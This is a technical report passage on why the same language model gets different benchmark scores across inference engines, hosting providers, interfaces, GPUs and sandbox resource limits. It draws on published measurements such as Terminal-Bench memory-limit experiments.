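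A difference of one word can change the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

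Many of these changes make no difference to the score. Yuan and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 12 combinations of batch size, number of graphics processors and processor type. In BF16, the outputs diverged on over 90% of the problems, but the score's standard deviation was only 1.0 points. With 32-bit numbers, which are much more precise, the outputs diverged on 2.2% of the problems.

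Rounding also doesn't push scores in one direction. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores, whereas removing the extra start token or the repetition penalty raised nearly every score it changed. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, most of the gains and losses from rounding should cancel, but GPQA-Diamond is small enough that a net change of seven answers moves the score by 3.5 points.

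### Why the order of addition changes

A busy engine combines requests from many users into a batch. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, divide up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, the other requests in the batch can also affect which parts are used, according to *DiFR* (2025).

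A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same outputs, but users can't control what others send. Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which people often blame for this variation, aren't the usual cause. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results.

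Pape and colleagues found one case where the timing of parallel work mattered. When two tokens had exactly the same score, LMDeploy's choice depended on which part of a parallel calculation finished first, while the reference always took the token with the lower number. Making LMDeploy follow the reference's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points and changed the five other scores they checked by half a point or less.

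Prefix caching can change the order of addition even when an engine handles one request at a time. Benchmark prompts often begin with the same instructions and worked examples. An engine with prefix caching saves its intermediate results for the shared beginning and computes only the rest of each prompt.

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of how caching can change a kernel's partial sums. A kernel that processes 128 tokens in blocks of 32 needs four blocks if it processes all the tokens together. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. When Pape and colleagues turned prefix caching off, the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score rose by 3.5 points on Ollama and fell by 0.5 points on llama.cpp, even though Ollama uses llama.cpp to run models.

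Batch-invariant kernels avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The kernels are slower, though. A test that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang based on the same work.

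Batch-invariant kernels can remove differences between one laboratory's runs at temperature 0, but they won't necessarily make two laboratories agree. *DiFR* notes that the results are identical only if the model, the inference software and the device all stay the same. In ISO's terms, these kernels reduce the repeatability variance and can leave the between-laboratory variance unchanged.

### The same model from different providers

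Epoch AI ran several open models, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and two versions of Kimi K2, on GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the hosting provider and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied with the provider, some more than others.

Many of the low scores came from missing or incomplete answers. Several providers, including DeepInfra, Parasail and GMICloud, returned rate-limit errors, which occur when a user sends too many requests in a short time. This happened most with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time. AtlasCloud and Mancer sometimes returned empty or unfinished responses that had not reached the token limit.

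When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting. The model therefore performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort.

Part of the measured difference between providers comes from a scoring choice. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this comparison, which it does not normally do in its published scores. If a provider refused 10% of requests, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score about 72%. The number of refusals can also depend on how quickly the laboratory sends requests, which is a run setting.

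Epoch AI left out providers whose token limits were too low for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens for this benchmark. This decision also makes the provider effect look smaller, because a laboratory that didn't notice such a limit would have reported a lower score.

With only four runs of each model, chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition and still found differences between providers.

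A routing service may also send requests from the same run to different providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British manifestos. They concluded that public weights and a temperature of 0 are not enough to make such results reproducible. In a round robin, switching providers within a run would add to the repeatability variance, as a change to a hosted model can.

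### What an interface can leave out

Epoch AI also cites a 23-point difference on tau-bench between two interfaces to MiniMax's M2 model. MiniMax (2025) describes the comparison a little differently. M2 alternates between reasoning and using tools, and MiniMax compared its scores when the software passed its earlier reasoning back at each step and when the software dropped it:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
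|---|---|---|---|
| Tau², a version of tau-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The interface matters because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format has no standard way to return earlier reasoning to the model. MiniMax added a field for it to its own version of the format, so a laboratory can now run the model with or without its earlier reasoning through the same interface. When that reasoning is missing, the cause is the serving software if the interface can't carry it, and a run setting if the interface can but the scaffold leaves it out.

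The 23-point difference is the largest of the five, and MiniMax gives no error bars. MiniMax also has an interest in the result, since it recommends its own service. Still, an agent that loses its earlier reasoning at every step could plausibly do much worse on long tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports a smaller gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface.

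### A parser inside the engine

Serving software can also cause parsing faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of about 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot AI's own service but only 218 on vLLM.

The main cause of the failures was an option that vLLM silently dropped, which left the prompt without the marker for the start of the model's reply. An engineer traced the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures. vLLM also turned empty messages into a data structure that then appeared in the prompt as text, and its parser discarded usable tool calls with slightly wrong labels, such as "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

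That parser is part of the engine, so a laboratory couldn't recover the lost calls by rescoring the server's responses. It would have to run the model again unless it had kept the raw text.

After Moonshot AI repaired the model's prompt template, the model made 1,007 valid tool calls and 318 invalid ones on vLLM. Some of the invalid calls were for tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot AI's service prevents such calls by restricting the model to the tools in the request, but vLLM didn't have this safeguard. Software that isn't released with the public weights can therefore raise a developer's own score.

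### Checking providers

Moonshot AI now publishes tests for comparing other providers with its own service. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied Kimi K2.6 in 2026, explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for an earlier model. Wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of these, so the company's service began enforcing a temperature of 1 and a top_p of 0.95 when the model reasons. Further tests found widespread differences between the official service and other providers.

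The tests include long mathematics problems, because short answers can hide caching bugs and the effects of quantization. They take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. They compare a provider's service with that of the developer, Moonshot AI, so they can't detect a fault that both share.

*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a much cheaper check. The study put 96 questions with one-word answers to 104 hosted copies of 14 open models, four times each. It compared the answers with profiles of known models and with answers from other providers of the same model. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20. Such a check can show that one copy behaves differently, but a laboratory would still have to run the benchmark to learn how much the score changes.

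Checking a provider once may not be enough. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that whether a provider is good enough depends on the task and changes over time, so laboratories would need to check their providers close to the time of the benchmark runs, preferably on similar tasks. If they use a router, they can also fix the provider and switch off automatic fallbacks, as *Forty Questions* did.

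## How much does the hardware change a score?

Researchers have measured the effects of accelerators and of an agent's sandbox in separate experiments.

### Why another processor can produce different text

Two accelerators, like two inference engines, can add the same numbers in different orders, and the resulting difference in rounding occasionally changes a token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces the differences between Nvidia's graphics processors to two causes. The software library that multiplies matrices contains many kernels and picks different ones for different generations of processor. The tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, also round in ways that vary between generations and that Nvidia does not document.

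Since software picks the kernel, part of this hardware effect comes from software. Cooper and colleagues ran an automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on the A100, L40S and H100 processors. The search picked the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single processor changed the settings for one of the nine sizes, because some options were almost equally fast.

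They then wrote kernels in which the order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. In seven test cases, all three processors produced exactly matching results. These kernels handle the linear layers, which account for most of a model's arithmetic, but other parts of the calculation could still differ. A round robin could use such kernels in every laboratory. If the laboratories still disagreed as much as before, rounding in the linear layers would not be the main cause.

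Some apparent hardware effects come from the prompt. The template for Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date into the instructions at the start of each prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, some processors received a different date from others. In comparisons that would otherwise have shown no differences between processors, up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different outputs. They avoided the problem by fixing the date. Two laboratories running the same model on different days could get different outputs for the same reason, even with identical machines.

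### Five clusters and 30 questions

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors and amounts of memory. On AIME'24, scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and up to 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

On AIME'24's 30 problems, eight points is two or three correct answers. The models also answer differently from run to run, because the researchers normally used a temperature of 0.8. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds (the starting values for the random choice of tokens), with the most variation on small benchmarks. The five clusters' averages would therefore have differed even if the hardware had no effect.

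The size of those chance differences depends on how many runs went into each average. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged several seeds on each cluster but do not say how many. Their default for AIME'24 was ten. The highest and lowest of five such averages are typically 2.3 standard errors apart. Using the standard deviations from the study's main results, five identical clusters would give:

| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Expected spread, ten runs each | Expected spread, three runs each | Reported spread |
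|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS1 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 6.3 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 6 |

If each cluster ran only three seeds, chance alone would explain both reported spreads. With ten seeds, a six-point spread for the DeepSeek model would still occur by chance about one time in five. An eight-point spread for OpenRS1 would occur by chance only about one time in forty, which is some evidence of a real difference.

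That evidence is weak, though. The OpenRS family has three models, and the comparison doesn't specify which one it used. For OpenRS2, the noisiest of the three, an 8-point spread would occur by chance about one time in seven. The 8- and 6-point gaps are also the largest that the researchers mention, and the largest of several gaps is more likely to look unusual by chance.

Using the same seeds on every cluster does not remove this noise. Once a rounding difference changes one token, the later random choices apply to different text, so the rest of the answer is much like a new sample. The hardware may well have caused the outputs to differ in this way. But hardware contributes to ISO's laboratory effect, B, only if some clusters give higher or lower scores on average, and the test doesn't show that they do.

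MATH500 would be a better benchmark for finding a hardware effect. With 500 problems, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.8 points for OpenRS1 and 0.3 for the DeepSeek model. With the study's default of three seeds, the highest and lowest scores from five identical clusters should differ by about 1.1 points for OpenRS1 and 0.4 for the DeepSeek model. A three-point gap on MATH500 would therefore be much stronger evidence than an eight-point gap on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw differences between clusters on MATH500 too.

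The number of questions has a similar effect when the temperature is 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the later version of the paper by Yuan and colleagues, gives standard deviations for the scores of four models, each run on either two or four graphics processors. In BF16 format, the standard deviations ranged from 1.9 to 8.4 points on AIME'24 and from 0.2 to 1.6 points on MATH500. Scores were not consistently more stable with either number of processors. Several of the AIME'24 values were 1.92, the standard deviation of three scores when two are equal and the third differs by one question.

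### Changing the processor or the engine

Pape and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between the effects of processors and engines. Their main experiment used an H100, but they also ran two models on GSM8K with an L40, which belongs to a different generation. The table shows scores in per cent and changes in points:

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 | Change | DeepSeek 7B, H100 | DeepSeek 7B, L40 | Change |
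|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.23 | 83.93 | −0.30 | 78.47 | 78.01 | −0.46 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 84.00 | −0.15 | 78.24 | 78.24 | 0.00 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 84.76 | +0.23 | 73.54 | 73.31 | −0.23 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 73.31 | −0.99 | 61.87 | 61.71 | −0.16 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 83.62 | −0.61 | 78.24 | 78.92 | +0.68 |

Switching processors changed these scores by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1.0. On both processors, the best and worst engines differed by 10 to 11 points for the Llama model and about 17 for the DeepSeek model. Switching engines could therefore change a score at least ten times as much as switching processors did.

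However, that ratio mostly reflects hidden defaults in Ollama and LMDeploy, such as the extra start token. If we leave out Ollama for both models and LMDeploy for the DeepSeek model, the remaining engines in the table differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the H100 and by 0.9 to 1.1 points on the L40. Changing the engine then has about as large an effect as changing the processor.

The L40 also wasn't clearly worse than the H100. Seven of the ten scores were lower on the L40, two were higher and one was the same, which could easily happen by chance. If the L40 made the models worse at arithmetic, it should have lowered the scores more consistently.

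The experiment can't rule out larger score changes on a benchmark that is smaller and harder than GSM8K. A net change of 13 correct answers moves a GSM8K score by one point but would move a GPQA-Diamond score by 6.6 points.

### Many different outputs, nearly the same scores

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested a small model tuned for questions about ageing. They first ran the test on an RTX 5090 graphics card, then repeated it in October 2026 on an RTX PRO 6000, which has the same chip architecture, with the same software and requests. They used batch-invariant kernels to keep other requests on the server from changing the outputs.

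About 58% of the requests produced different tokens on the second card, but the model's accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration on any of the three question sets. Of the 54 differences in accuracy that Xu and Chen calculated, two had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, about as many as chance would produce. They rechecked nine of their original conclusions, and none changed.

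The cloud provider shut down the original machine during the study, so the work continued on another RTX PRO 6000. Repeating 900 requests for each of three models on the new machine gave outputs identical to the originals. The different tokens on the RTX 5090 therefore probably came from the type of card, not from ordinary variation between runs.

Results for individual questions help explain why the scores hardly moved. Xu and Chen also compared two runs of an untuned Qwen3 model on 799 MMLU-Pro questions, one on each type of card. The model was right both times or wrong both times on 92.2% of the questions, so its result changed on about 62. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change would have a standard deviation of √62, or about eight questions, which is one percentage point.

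The same rate of changed results would matter more on a smaller benchmark:

| Questions | Expected number with a changed result | Standard deviation of the change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 799 | 62 | 1.0 |
| 198 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2 | 5.1 |

Two clusters could therefore differ by five points on AIME'24 even if neither processor is better. The table is only a rough guide, because Xu and Chen did not test whether the cards caused the changes on MMLU-Pro, and long answers to hard problems may change more often.

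### One type of processor or several

*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of Qwen3-14B on H800 processors only with runs on a mixture of processors. The paper's collaborative tests used H800s, A800s and RTX 5090s. One benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

| Benchmark | H800 only: mean (standard deviation) | Mixed: mean (standard deviation) | Difference in means |
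|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.27 (0.64) | 96.01 (0.88) | 0.26 |
| HumanEval | 95.04 (2.06) | 94.36 (2.75) | 0.68 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.73 (5.43) | 60.05 (6.81) | 1.68 |

The published error bars imply about 100 runs in each condition. On that basis, the differences are 1.9 to 2.4 times their standard errors, and all three favour the H800. The mixed runs also varied more. If we treated the H800 variance as ISO's repeatability variance and the mixed variance as its reproducibility variance, the hardware would account for 36% of the total variance for GPQA-Diamond.

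The standard deviations are too large for that calculation to be reliable. If the outcomes on different questions are independent, the binomial formula gives a maximum standard deviation of 3.5 points for a GPQA-Diamond score of 61.73%, but the standard deviation of the H800 runs was 5.4 points. In another experiment in the paper, all the runs used one configuration, but averages of ten full GPQA-Diamond runs had a standard deviation of 4.25 points, when it should have been at most 1.1.

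Something besides random token choices therefore seems to have changed between runs, even when the processor was supposed to be the same. That unknown change could also have caused the small differences between the two conditions. Yang and colleagues' recommendation to test on several kinds of hardware is sensible, but their results don't show how much of the disagreement the processors caused.

Nvidia makes all the processors named in these score comparisons. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) includes Huawei's Ascend 910, but in a study of how token probabilities vary. Comparing benchmark scores across different manufacturers' accelerators would be a harder test of how much hardware changes a score.

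### When a sandbox runs out of memory

Hardware limits can have larger effects in an agent's sandbox. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* attributes the mismatch to how the cluster enforced the benchmark's memory and processor specifications.

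The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of resources for each container in advance, and shuts the container down if its use reaches a separate kill limit. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended only one amount for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used it as both the allocation and the limit.

Suppose a task specifies 4 GB of memory, and the agent installs a program that briefly needs 5 GB. If the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit are both 4 GB, the container is killed during the installation. If the kill limit is 12 GB instead, the container can use the extra gigabyte and continue, provided that the server has memory to spare. The official leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

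Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout. The results at three of the settings were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The specified amount | 5.8% | 0 |
| Three times the specified amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within chance |
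| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the limit to three times the specification prevented almost two thirds of the infrastructure errors but did not significantly change the success rate. Anthropic found that most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit were not on track to solve the task anyway. Counting crashes can therefore exaggerate how many points a laboratory has lost. The safety institutes' searches for error messages in agent logs could do the same.

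Removing the limit altogether cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would leave more than two points of the increase unexplained. Anthropic concludes that the extra resources let agents use methods that would not otherwise have worked, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

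One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. Two laboratories with different memory limits could therefore find different score gaps between the same two models.

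The effect had the same direction for the other Anthropic models that the company tested, but its size varied, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. A laboratory therefore can't simply add six points to every score from a strict sandbox.

### A smaller effect on SWE-bench

Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily as memory increased, but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. SWE-bench tasks generally need fewer resources, so a smaller effect makes sense.

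Chance could explain much of that difference. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for one run of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The same randomness per task would give a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for one run of 227 tasks, or 0.7 for an average of ten runs. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 1.0 point, so 1.54 points is not clearly more than chance would produce. The steady rise makes a real effect somewhat more likely.

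Anthropic recommends that laboratories running these benchmarks be skeptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless they know the resource settings match. Moderate differences in resources changed its Terminal-Bench scores by almost two points, and ordinary sampling error adds to that.

### Is a memory limit part of the hardware?

Anthropic found the six-point difference on Terminal-Bench by changing the containers' resource limits, and it does not describe changing the servers underneath. Such limits are often a matter of configuration. On the same server with 64 GB of memory, an operator can change a container's limit from 4 GB to 12 GB. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a laboratory's choice about resources more directly than the effect of using a different computer.

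Hardware still restricts that choice. A laboratory can't give a container 12 GB on a machine that has only 8 GB. Even on a larger server, a container can use memory above its guaranteed allocation only when other containers aren't using it. The same kill limit might therefore cause failures on a busy server but not on a quiet one. The number of tasks a laboratory runs at once, which is also a choice, would then affect the score too.

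To separate the effects of configuration and hardware, a laboratory could run the benchmark on one machine with several resource limits, then on several machines with one limit. If the score changes only in the first test, the configuration is responsible. Two laboratories can check more quickly by comparing their guaranteed allocations and kill limits before they compare processors.

Processor speed and the speed at which the accelerators generate the model's text matter mainly when an agent is close to its time limit. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task and has one hour. At one minute per step, it finishes with ten minutes left, but at 90 seconds per step, it runs out of time after 40 steps. A longer time limit would let it finish on the same hardware.

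Anthropic noticed that its agents' success rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model's service responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though it had not measured this formally. A developer can reserve machines for its own evaluations, but an outside laboratory usually shares the service with other customers. Anthropic suggests running a benchmark at several times of day and on several days to average out the variation.

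### How later versions of Terminal-Bench set resources

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed their specifications. With the release of version 2.1 in May, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had given agents too few resources. For each of these tasks, at least one valid solution, from either the benchmark itself or a leading model, could not consistently finish.

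The largest improvement after the repairs was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and resources can't explain all of it. The eight tasks make up 9.0% of the benchmark, so an agent that went from always failing them to always passing them would gain 9.0 points. At least 3.1 points must have come from something else, such as the repairs to unclear instructions and outdated software, or chance. Resources probably contributed much less than 9.0 points, because agents could sometimes solve those tasks under the old limits.

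For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's calibration method. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then looked for a reasonable setting that did not change the final results. Setting a limit this way is better than basing it on the memory used by one reference solution, because another correct solution may need more.

Anthropic recommended that benchmarks specify a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher kill limit for each task. The two should be set so that scores at those amounts differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met that condition. The right multiple will vary between benchmarks, so it has to be tested for each one.

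Version 4.0 produced fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. According to Terminal-Bench, most of the remaining errors occurred because a model refused a task or exceeded its output-token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still had some trouble with time and output limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not enabled a setting that allows longer outputs, and a laboratory that enabled it might get a higher score for Sonnet 5 on the same machines.
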